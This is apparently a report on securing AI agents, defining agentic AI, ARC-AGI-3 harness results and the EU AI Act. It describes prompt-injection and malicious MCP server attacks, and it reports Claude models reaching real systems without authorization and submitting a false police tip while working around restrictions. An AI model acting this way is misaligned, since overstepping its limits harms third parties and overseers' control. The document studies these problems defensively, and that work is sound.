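The apostrophe in O'Brien ends the name too early, and the database tries to read the remaining letters as part of the command. Here the result is only an error, but an attacker can choose text that changes what the command does, which is called SQL injection. The remedy is to send the command and the name separately:

```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?
```

The database parses the structure of the command before filling in the name, so it always treats the name's characters as data. This is possible because SQL has a formal grammar, which lets software determine exactly where the command ends and the data begins.

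A language model has no equivalent of the question mark that serves as a placeholder for data in a parameterized SQL query. A customer's message is data, but it is also supposed to influence what the agent does. The agent should act on "Please cancel my order" but not on "please cancel everyone's orders." The two requests have the same grammar, so software can't tell from the form of the text which one is legitimate.

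### What an attack needs in order to do harm

An agent that obeys hostile text does little damage if it has nothing to leak and no way to act. Willison (2026) uses the name "lethal trifecta" for a combination of three things: access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. A shop might run several agents with different combinations:

| Agent's job | Private data | Outside text | Can send or change things | What hostile text could cause |
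|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize public reviews for staff | No | Yes | No | A misleading summary |
| Email sales figures to managers | Yes | No | Yes | Nothing, as long as outsiders can't add text to the figures |
| Create return labels on request | No | Yes | Yes | Unwanted labels |
| Handle complaints and refunds | Yes | Yes | Yes | A leaked address or a wrong refund |

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads outside text and can send information out. An agent without access to private data can still cost a shop money, because outside text can lead it to issue a wrong refund if it has the power to pay.

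The combination can also arise by accident. A user might connect separate MCP servers for email, web search and private notes. Each server may be reasonable by itself, but the host puts text from all three into the same context, so a web page can influence what the model does with the notes. A reviewer who approves servers one at a time would miss this.

Claude's chat service shows how hard it is to remove one of the three elements. It can remember a user's earlier conversations, and its tool for fetching web pages can both bring in hostile text and leak data through the addresses it visits. Anthropic's documentation for the developers' version of the tool recommends using it only in trusted environments or with information that isn't sensitive (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic also added a software rule outside the model that lets the chat service's tool open only exact addresses that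 the user has typed or that a companion search tool has returned. Such a rule protects only against the kinds of leak its developers anticipate. Willison thought this one was well designed, but reported in July 2026 that Ayush Paul had found a hole in it.

### Poisoned tools and borrowed authority

Hostile text can also come from a tool's description, which the model reads before it calls any tool. Bühler and colleagues distinguish several attacks by a malicious MCP server. In tool poisoning, the description contains instructions for the model. In a puppet attack, one server's description changes how the model uses another server's tools. In a rug pull, the server behaves well until the user trusts it, then changes the description.

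A host can guard against the last of these by storing the description that the user approved and refusing any other. This doesn't help if the first version was already hostile, or if malicious code comes with a harmless description. Bühler and colleagues reproduce the code of a supposed Google Maps server that appears to contact Google but secretly sends its requests elsewhere. Here the model receives no hostile text that it could refuse to follow. Many MCP servers run as programs on the user's own computer with all the privileges of the agent that started them, so a malicious one may be able to read any file that the agent can.

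Attackers can also misuse permissions that someone else has given an agent. The customer who bought the lamp can't open the record for order B280, the rug, but the shop's agent can. If a message gets the agent to read out the rug customer's address, the agent's request to the database looks like any other from an authorized account. Security engineers call a program tricked in this way a confused deputy.

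The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a related problem in proxies, programs that stand between MCP clients and an outside service. Gupta explains in *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* that a proxy can fail to distinguish between the clients it acts for and give a user's authorization to an attacker's client.

For the support desk, the best remedy is to start each conversation by giving the agent a new credential that gives access only to that customer's orders. A request for B280 would then fail no matter what the model had read.

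### What the July 2026 version of MCP changed

The July 2026 revision of MCP closed some gaps of this kind. Besides the checks against authorization mix-ups and mismatched headers, it now lets a server send the user a question only while the server is processing a request from the client, according to the Model Context Protocol project. Earlier versions merely recommended this limit. An employee should therefore never see a refund question unless someone's request led to it. A malicious server can still send a misleading question during a call.

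Other protections became the job of the developers who run servers and applications. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, and the security company Akamai, whose analysis SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarizes, list several such duties:

| Feature | What developers now have to do |
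|---|---|
| The client holds a record of the server's progress | Check that nobody has altered the record |
| The model passes handles between calls | Check on every request that the caller may use that handle |
| Long tasks run without a session | Tie each task to an identity and limit the resources it can use |
| Servers can supply interactive pages (MCP Apps) | Keep hostile code out of the pages |

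The first duty arises because the record comes back from the client and, as Akamai points out, the server can't simply trust it. Suppose a refund server writes "€60, order B208" into the record while it waits for an employee's approval. If the client returns "€600, order B208" and the server doesn't check for changes, it pays €600. If the server had signed the record with a secret key, it would detect the change and refuse the refund.

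Kale goes further and treats a handle that someone reads or plants through prompt injection as a valid credential, which is true only if the server accepts the handle as proof of permission. If the server also checks who is calling, an outsider gains nothing from the handle alone, though planted text could still lead the shop's own agent to use the wrong handle.

Kale argues more broadly that the revision "shifts enforcement from the protocol to your endpoints and developers". The shift may be smaller than this suggests. Most of the servers surveyed for the proposal to remove sessions did not use the session identifier, so they had no session-based protection to lose.

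Neither the revision nor any other change to authorization can solve prompt injection. A token shows which program sent a request, but not whether the shop's instructions or a caption on a photograph led the model to write it.

### Training and filters

The most direct defense is to train the model to ignore instructions in outside text. Developers can also use the prompt to discourage the model from following such instructions, for example by repeating the user's request after each piece of outside text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that these methods provide no formal guarantee and remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps changing the text until it works.

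Even a low success rate for attacks can be too high if an attacker can keep trying, because the risk compounds as it does for errors over many steps. If a model resists 99% of independent attempts, an attacker who makes 100 has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Training is still worthwhile because it makes attacks slower and easier to notice. But the shop shouldn't rely on the model's resistance alone to protect its bank account from malicious messages.

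A filter is a separate program, often another model, that checks for hostile incoming text or suspicious outgoing actions. Suppose 10,000 messages include ten hostile ones, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag about 109 messages, of which roughly 100 are harmless. Blocking them all would leave about 100 customers without help, and about one in 20 hostile messages would still get through.

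An advantage of filtering actions rather than text is that the filter can check what the agent is about to do without having to recognize the attack that caused it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a classifier for its test environments. If the classifier detects an escape attempt, it stops the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a person. A detection always triggers the block, but the classifier can miss an attempt.

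### Sandboxes and permissions

A sandbox can guarantee that an agent doesn't reach a certain network or file, provided the sandbox has no flaws and is set up correctly. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. For the tests, the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but an outside company's test environment had an open connection. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment.

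Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model look for weaknesses in it under close supervision. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies if the sandbox fails, while a claim that turns out to be false may lead the model to doubt whether the systems it sees are real.

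Permissions can be narrower than a sandbox. AgentBound, a system by Bühler and colleagues, gives each MCP server a list of the files, networks and secrets it may use, much as Android does for phone apps. Software outside the model and the server enforces the list. The fake maps server could not have contacted its secret address if its list had contained only Google's address.

The team collected the 296 most popular MCP servers and showed that software can write such lists from a server's code. They sent 96 of the lists to the servers' developers for review, and according to those who replied, 80.9% were correct without changes. Errors in the rest matter in practice because a missing permission breaks the tool and an extra one allows more than it should. Enforcing the lists blocked most of the threats in several malicious servers and added an average of 0.6 milliseconds. The small delay is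 encouraging, but the security result comes from only a few servers and may not hold for attacks designed with AgentBound in mind.

The enforcement has to happen outside the model, a point that Nannini and colleagues also make about cybersecurity duties under the EU's AI Act. It also has to cover totals. A limit of €100 per refund doesn't stop an agent from issuing 500 refunds overnight, which could cost the shop €50,000. An additional limit of €1,000 a day caps the shop's daily loss at that amount, whatever the model reads or writes. But on a busy day, the seventeenth customer seeking a refund for a broken €60 lamp has to wait for an employee.

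Permissions cannot prevent harm that an agent does through actions they allow. For example, software can check whether an agent may send email to a certain address, but not whether the email's contents are true. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge this as a general limitation of access control, known as the "semantic gap".

### Human approval

A person can judge some things that a permission rule can't check, such as whether a customer's story makes sense. If the harness waits for approval, no refund goes out until someone presses a button, but that person may press it without thinking about the refund.

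Suppose the agent makes 400 refund requests a day and one of them is wrong. An employee who spends ten seconds on each would need 67 minutes, and would approve 399 of them. After a few days, many people would stop reading closely, which is called approval fatigue. If the shop requires approval only for refunds above €100, there might be eight requests a day, and the employee can look up each order. Small mistakes would then go through without review, so the threshold works best with a daily limit.

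Anthropic found a similar weakness in how it reviewed training environments. Automated monitors flagged some environments as flawed, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. These reviewers were checking environments rather than approving an agent's actions, but they had the same difficulty picking out the real problems in a stream of warnings.

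If the model writes the summary that the employee sees, hostile text can influence the summary as well as the request. The summary might say "Refund €100 on order B208, as agreed", which looks harmless even if the order cost only €60. The harness should show the price from the order database next to the requested amount so that the employee can compare them.

### CaMeL: choosing the actions before reading the data

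CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, comes closest to the remedy for SQL injection. It prevents outside text from determining the agent's actions by splitting the work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a privileged model that reads the trusted request and writes a Python program setting out which tools to call and in what order. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text but cannot influence that order.

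For the lamp, the program might look like this in simplified form:

```
order    = look_up_order(conversation.order_id)
policy   = read_policy("damaged goods")
delivery = check_delivery(order.id)
damaged  = ask_quarantined_model(
               "Does this message report damage on arrival?",
               message, answer = "yes or no")

if damaged == "yes" and delivery.days_ago <= policy.days:
    issue_refund(order.id, order.price)
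```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. Only the quarantined model reads the caption on the photograph, so the caption can at most reverse that model's yes-or-no answer. It can't add a call to another tool, because the program is written before the model reads the caption.

Separating the two models is not enough for every task, because some programs have to pass untrusted values to a tool. If the program took the refund amount from the customer's message, the caption could supply the €100 without changing the order of the steps. CaMeL therefore attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value to record where it came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the arguments and their labels to a policy, a short function that returns "allow" or "deny". The shop's policy could allow a refund only if the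 amount came from the order database. A second policy could stop the agent from sending a customer's address to anyone but that customer.

Researchers have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data agents read while they do ordinary tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the attacks. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, it was substantially more secure than three simpler defenses: removing tools that the task doesn't need, marking outside text as untrusted, and repeating the user's request after that text. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without a defense. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that this gap will narrow as models get better at planning and writing code.

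CaMeL is harder to apply to the support desk than to a personal assistant because its guarantee depends on a trusted request. An assistant gets that request from its owner, but the support desk gets it from a customer, who might be the attacker. The shop would have to write the trusted request itself, such as "handle a damage claim", and treat the customer's whole message as data. That works for the lamp, but it brings the system close to a workflow and fits poorly if a customer raises three unexpected problems at once. Giving the model more freedom to react to what it reads also gives the text more influence over its actions.

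CaMeL also can't verify that the quarantined model's answer is correct. If a customer who dropped the lamp writes that it arrived broken, the program will pay the refund as its policies allow, whether or not the customer also tries to trick the model.

### Unintended actions without hostile text

All of these defenses assume that the danger comes from outside. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes cases in which Claude itself chose an action that nobody wanted, during tests and in the company's own work. They fall into four categories:

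- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- getting around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages

Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company described the real-world impact as minimal and the behavior as significantly less severe than in the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier.

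In the best-documented case, on July 18, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in and submitted the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them on October 7.

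Anthropic calls most of the behavior "persistence", meaning that when Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. It has also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring software reliably catches such actions. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that, according to Anthropic, the software blocked every case in the report. That doesn't show how it would handle a new kind of workaround. Rijo also points out that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, so the cases show that Claude can act this way but not how often it does.

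CaMeL would offer less protection here, because the privileged model writes the plan and may include the unwanted step in it. Permissions would help when software can recognize the unwanted action. A rule against submitting any form on a live website would have stopped the police tip. But many useful web agents have to submit forms, and a rule that permits this would allow an invented tip as well as an honest one.

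The action loop also makes persistence risky, because each time the harness refuses an action, the model runs again and may choose another unwanted one. Suppose that after each refusal the model has a 2% chance of finding a harmful route that the rules allow. After 20 refusals, the chance that it has found one is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. A harness could reduce this risk by ending the run after two or three refusals and passing the task to a person. Anthropic's classifier for test environments ends the task at the first alarm.

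### What deterministic controls can bound

Engineers often say that deterministic controls bound an agent's stochastic behavior. This is true of the set of actions the agent can carry out. Let P be the set of actions that the software permits, q(a | x) the probability that the agent carries out action a in context x, and h(a) the harm it would do. The expected harm at one step is

Σ_{a∈P} q(a | x) · h(a)

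Permissions and sandboxes determine P. If the software works as intended, an action outside P cannot be executed, whatever an attacker writes. Training, prompts and filters can lower q but seldom bring it to zero. CaMeL's policies restrict P, and its fixed program limits how much outside text can affect q.

A shop can therefore make its firmest promise about the most harmful action left in P. If the agent can pay at most €100 per refund and €1,000 a day, the shop knows the most it can lose on refunds without knowing anything about the model, though it doesn't know which customers will get the money. Limits on actions also can't help the customer whose agent opened the wrong policy page and never issued the €60 refund, because permissions can't make an agent act.

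## Does an agent differ from a model in kind or in degree?

A shop that uses an agent to issue refunds can loosen its permissions one at a time, which makes agency look like a matter of degree. But the model inside the agent can't issue refunds without the software around it, which looks like a difference in kind. Official definitions reflect both views and differ on which systems count as agentic.

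### Official definitions, 2023 to 2026

Osmond and Jego surveyed eleven legal and policy frameworks in *Mind the Gap* (2026) and found that official texts from 2023 and 2024 had no separate category for agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, defined AI systems in general and noted that these systems vary in autonomy. Definitions of agents followed in 2025 and 2026.

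One of the narrowest definitions of agentic AI comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025) describes an AI agent as a single system that uses tools to achieve simple goals. It reserves "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents and have a memory that lasts beyond one task. Its example is a medical system in which one agent analyzes scans, another retrieves the patient's records, a third suggests diagnoses and a fourth coordinates the rest. Most practical applications at the time were single agents for jobs such as coding or customer service, under significant human oversight. The EDPS wrote that these "cannot be considered Agentic AI".

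The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) similarly distinguishes AI agents from agentic AI. According to *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary on the OECD's AI website, an AI agent acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed. Agentic AI "generally" means several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and work for long periods with minimal supervision. The distinction may come partly from academic work, since the EDPS and the French research institute Inria (2026) both cite a 2025 taxonomy called *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*.

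Three bodies that published in January 2026 did not require several agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives it tools for "discretionary actions". NIST treats "AI agents" and "agentic AI" as two names for the same thing. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO, likewise describes agentic AI as a foundation model integrated with tools, and leaves chatbots without external tools out of its report. In Singapore, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) emphasizes planning over several steps. (IMDA is the country's media and technology regulator.)

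| Body | Tools | Several steps | Autonomy | Memory | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDPS | Essential | Implied | Essential, but the amount varies | Essential | Essential |
| OECD | As needed | Implied | Essential, with minimal supervision | No mention | Essential |
| ICO | Essential | Implied | Essential, but the amount varies | Likely | Optional |
| NIST | Essential | Implied | Essential | No mention | Optional |
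| IMDA | Essential for acting | Essential | Usual, to some degree | Optional | Optional |

The EDPS and OECD rows list the requirements for agentic AI, and the OECD row is based on the summary. None of the five explicitly requires an action loop, though planning and adapting over several steps usually involve one. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), defines an AI agent much more broadly, as an AI system that "uses language models to meet a goal". Taken literally, this definition would include a chatbot translating a letter.

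The agent that refunded the cracked lamp counts as agentic AI under NIST's definition but only as an AI agent under the EDPS's. Suppose the shop adds an orchestrator, keeps notes between cases, and splits the work between one agent that reads records and another that pays refunds. The new system would meet the EDPS's main conditions for agentic AI, even though it would have the same tools and the same €1,000 daily limit on refunds. The number of agents helps identify coordination problems, but it doesn't show how much change a system can make.

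### The case for a difference in kind

Osmond, a law researcher, and Jego, an engineering researcher, also reject the number of agents as a test. They argue that the action loop with tools makes a system agentic, and they call the change from a standard language model to such a system a "difference in kind".

Osmond and Jego consider it a fallacy to describe autonomy in levels. Such a scale treats a chatbot and an agent that calls outside services as if they differed only in how closely a person supervises them. But to turn a chatbot into an agent, a developer has to write the loop and connect the tools, not just remove the supervisor. Osmond and Jego want regulators to examine that software and its permissions, which an auditor can inspect, instead of the model's apparent reasoning.

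Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades for autonomy don't by themselves show what kind of difference separates two systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is one point above chat-only ChatGPT-3.5 and one point below Waymo's driverless car, but the first gap includes the addition of tools, while the second is between two systems that can already act.

Some of Osmond and Jego's criticism was out of date when they published it in March 2026. They fault NIST's 2023 framework and Singapore's 2020 framework, but NIST and Singapore had both published documents about agents in January that discuss tools and the software around the model. Their argument is also inconsistent, because their proposed definition requires "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree, and they describe some systems as "highly agentic".

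### The case for a difference in degree

Many official scales grade autonomy by how much a person does. Singapore's framework has four levels of human involvement, which might look like this on the support desk:

| Level | On the support desk |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | An employee approves every step, including looking up the order |
| Agent and human collaborate | An employee approves every refund and can take over at any time |
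| Agent operates, human approves | An employee approves only refunds above €100 |
| Agent operates, human observes | Nobody approves refunds, but the shop audits them later |

The DRCF, the forum of UK regulators, describes five levels of autonomy: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. An assistant plans a few steps but leaves execution to the user, while an operator completes a limited workflow once someone authorizes it. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 also grades automation, and Nannini and colleagues equate its fifth level with full autonomy. They treat a system that could change its own goals or area of use without outside control as a separate case, which they regard as science fiction.

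A single scale can be misleading if it combines things that vary separately. If one agent can read any record without approval but cannot make payments, and another can make payments but needs approval for each refund, neither is clearly more autonomous. Singapore avoids this by separating an agent's "action-space", meaning what it may do, from its autonomy in deciding when and how to do it. The ICO lists five separate measures, including the four that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use. The fifth is underspecification, or how far an agent can reach a goal without being told how.

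A better argument for a difference in degree is that a person can replace the loop. Suppose an employee describes the lamp to a chatbot without tools. The chatbot recommends checking the order, so the employee finds the record and pastes it into the chat. The chatbot then recommends reading the policy on damaged goods, and so on until the employee pays the refund. The model chooses the same steps as it would in an agent, but the employee carries them out. The shop could then automate the employee's part gradually, starting with the order lookup and ending with the payment.

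This example also shows that Osmond and Jego's contrast between a "single inference pass" and a loop is imprecise. Even a chatbot runs the model once for every token, and it can respond to new information over a long conversation. An agent is distinctive because software executes the model's chosen action and returns the result without a person having to do either.

### What is yes-or-no and what varies

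With that correction, a system either has a loop or doesn't. It has one if the harness allows the model a second action, which the model can base on the result of the first. In the gradual version of the support desk, the loop first appears when software looks up an order and returns the record to the model.

But this test says little about what a system can do. Consider five versions of the support desk, all with a limit of €1,000 a day on automatic refunds:

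| What the system does | Loop? | Most it can pay in a day without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a reply to the customer | No | €0 |
| Reads the complaint, makes one refund request and stops | No | €1,000 |
| Looks up records, then drafts a reply | Yes | €0 |
| Looks up records and requests refunds for an employee to approve | Yes | €0 |
| Looks up records and pays refunds itself | Yes | €1,000 |

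The second system can pay as much as the fifth despite having no loop, while the third has a loop but can't pay anything. A regulator concerned about financial losses should therefore ask about permissions and approvals as well as the loop. The loop still matters because it lets an agent recover from a mistake, compound it, or try another route after a refusal.

An agent differs in kind from a standalone model in how it is built, while agents differ from one another in degree. The ICO's description is consistent with both points. Under it, a model must have tools to be an agent, but how agentic it is can "vary significantly" depending on which tools it has.

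### Whether agency is in the model or the harness

Osmond and Jego also argue that agency doesn't depend on how advanced a model is. They say a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has "zero agency", while a smaller, older model in a loop with permission to change a database is "highly agentic".

This is right if agency means the power to change something. If the shop removes the refund tool, even the best model can't pay the customer. If it keeps the tool but uses a much weaker model, the agent can still pay out €1,000 a day, though more of the money may go to the wrong customers.

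The argument is weaker if agency means the ability to achieve a goal. AutoGPT had a loop and tools in 2023 but often got stuck. Developers have since trained models for agentic work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models to reason before tool calls and to keep that reasoning in the conversation history. Some of what makes an agent effective is therefore in the model's parameters before anyone connects the model to a tool.

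Osmond and Jego also overstate the harness's power when they count the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) among the strict limits on an agent's behavior. Unlike permissions, instructions limit an agent only as far as the model has learned to follow them.

An agent's memory is usually stored text, and the model's parameters stay fixed during use. But a saved note about an earlier refund can change the agent's next action, so the system's state has changed even though the model is the same. The claim that the system "has not changed at all" in such cases therefore goes too far.

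### What ARC-AGI-3 shows

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games that test how well an AI system can learn and pursue a goal without instructions. The system receives a grid of colored cells and a list of legal actions and has to work out the rules and the aim by playing. The score is based on how many actions the system takes on each level compared with a human baseline. To score 100%, it has to complete every level in no more actions than the baseline.

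ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, now reports results with two harnesses. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it describes the standard harness as minimal and the same for every company's models. This harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The other, called the "provider adapter," uses features that the model's developer designed to manage long contexts. For OpenAI's models, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

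*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the provider adapter. On the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Changing the software around the same model therefore raised its score by about 30 percentage points.

ARC Prize published more detailed results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra in September. It ran the model with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much the model reasons before acting.

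| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effect of effort depends on the harness, and vice versa. Raising the effort from low to maximum adds 45.2 points with the standard harness but only 0.6 with the adapter, partly because scores near 100% have little room to rise. Switching from the standard harness to the adapter adds 80.5 points at low effort and 35.9 at maximum. The harness therefore doesn't contribute a fixed share of the score. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the best run with the standard harness.

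OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. At the time, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It could still see its past moves and brief notes, but the harness deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. ARC Prize defended its standardized setup as a way to compare models fairly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

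Both positions are reasonable because the two harnesses serve different purposes. A researcher comparing models needs to keep the harness constant, while a company choosing an agent wants to know how well the whole system works. But even the standard harness suits some models better than others, so its results don't measure a model in isolation.

The Next Web's headline about GPT-6 Astra, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. With the standard harness, the best score on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish, was 0.51% in March 2026. It rose to 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol in July and 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize may have adjusted the harness in that time, but an increase of that size is strong evidence that the models improved. The adapter lets the model keep using what it has already worked out, but doesn't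 supply the rules of the games or a strategy for winning them.

A harness can make a much larger difference than it did in OpenAI's own experiment. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Schema, a harness that has a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.33% in the official harness. The researchers did not change the model's parameters, but they reran it at a higher effort on games where it scored below 80 and kept the better result, which would have raised the score somewhat.

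Better models may also take over work that a harness used to do. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in another harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened in the game. Schema builds a similar method into its harness. Similarly, chain of thought was a prompting technique in 2022 and is now a skill that developers train into models.

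The results have limited relevance to a support desk. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. The standard harness and the adapter present the same games with the same legal moves, so the gap between their results reflects how well the model can use its past work, not what it is allowed to do. A similar change to the refund agent's memory might help it find the right policy for the cracked lamp, but wouldn't raise its €1,000 daily limit.

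## How the law classifies agents: the EU AI Act and other rules, 2021 to 2026

The EU's AI Act sets some requirements for models and others for the systems built around them. An agent combines a model and a system, often built by different companies, so its legal treatment depends on who built which part and what the agent is for. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if they sell their AI in the EU or people there use its output.

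### How models got rules of their own

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The draft followed EU product safety law, in which a manufacturer declares what a product is for and riskier purposes bring stricter rules. This works for software with a specific purpose, such as sorting job applications, but not for a language model that can do many different tasks. Lawmakers therefore added separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models late in the negotiations (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The Act entered into force in August 2024.

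Four passages in the final text separate models from systems:

- Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence its surroundings.
- Article 3(63) defines a GPAI model by its "significant generality" and its wide range of tasks and uses.
- Article 3(66) defines a GPAI system as an AI system that is based on a GPAI model and can serve a variety of purposes.
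- Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

The Act does not define "AI model" on its own, so Hacker and Holweg use a definition from computer science, the function f(x; θ). They class an agent as an AI system because it has an interface and tools as well as that function. If its model lets it handle many kinds of task, the agent is also a general-purpose AI (GPAI) system, even if a customer uses it for only one. This second label has little practical effect, because the Act's extra duties for GPAI fall on model providers.

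Under the EU AI Act, a provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. A model has a provider but no deployer. The duties for a system depend on its purpose, which can be prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk or minimal-risk, and national authorities generally enforce them. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models.

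### Two thresholds for models

The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video, and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. This threshold is only a guide. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, such as the risk of major accidents or disruption to critical sectors.

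A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about three times the lower threshold and a thirtieth of the higher one.

Every provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model must document it, have a copyright policy and give information to companies that build on it. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties.

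### One agent, two uses

Suppose a software company builds an agent on another company's model, which poses systemic risk, and sells the agent to a hotel. The agent can search the web, fill in forms, and read and send email. The hotel first uses it to book restaurant tables for its guests.

Booking tables is a limited-risk use, so the main duty is transparency. The software company must design the agent so that guests who chat with it can tell it is AI. No disclosure is necessary when the agent books through an automated form. Hacker and Holweg think the same is true of an email to the restaurant, because the person reading it does not interact directly with the agent. That view may be hard to defend if the restaurant replies with a question and the agent answers within seconds. The case for disclosure would be much clearer if the agent phoned the restaurant.

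Next, the hotel has the agent read applications for a waiter's job, rank the applicants and email the rejections. The model, harness and tools are the same as before, including the email tool the agent used to write to the restaurants. But the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment as high-risk.

| Company | Booking tables | Screening applicants |
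|---|---|---|
| Provider of the model | Documentation, copyright policy, information for builders, and the extra duties for systemic risk | The same |
| Provider of the agent | Disclose that it is AI; mark generated content in machine-readable form | The same, plus risk management, data governance, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Deployer of the agent | Few duties, such as labeling deepfakes | The same, plus monitoring the agent in operation |

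If the software company sold the agent for hiring, the company is the provider and the hotel is the deployer. But if the company sold it only for guest services, the hotel changed the agent's purpose by using it for hiring, and Article 25(1)(c) makes the hotel the provider of a high-risk system. The hotel would then have to account for the quality of training data it has never seen. Negotiators removed GPAI model providers from the duty to help such new providers, and Hacker and Holweg want the duty extended to those model providers.

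The classification is less clear if the software company sells the agent as an assistant for any office task. Hacker and Holweg argued in April 2026 that a general purpose does not make a system high-risk. If it did, they reason, Article 25(1)(c) would have nothing to apply to, since it covers general-purpose systems that become high-risk only through a later change of purpose.

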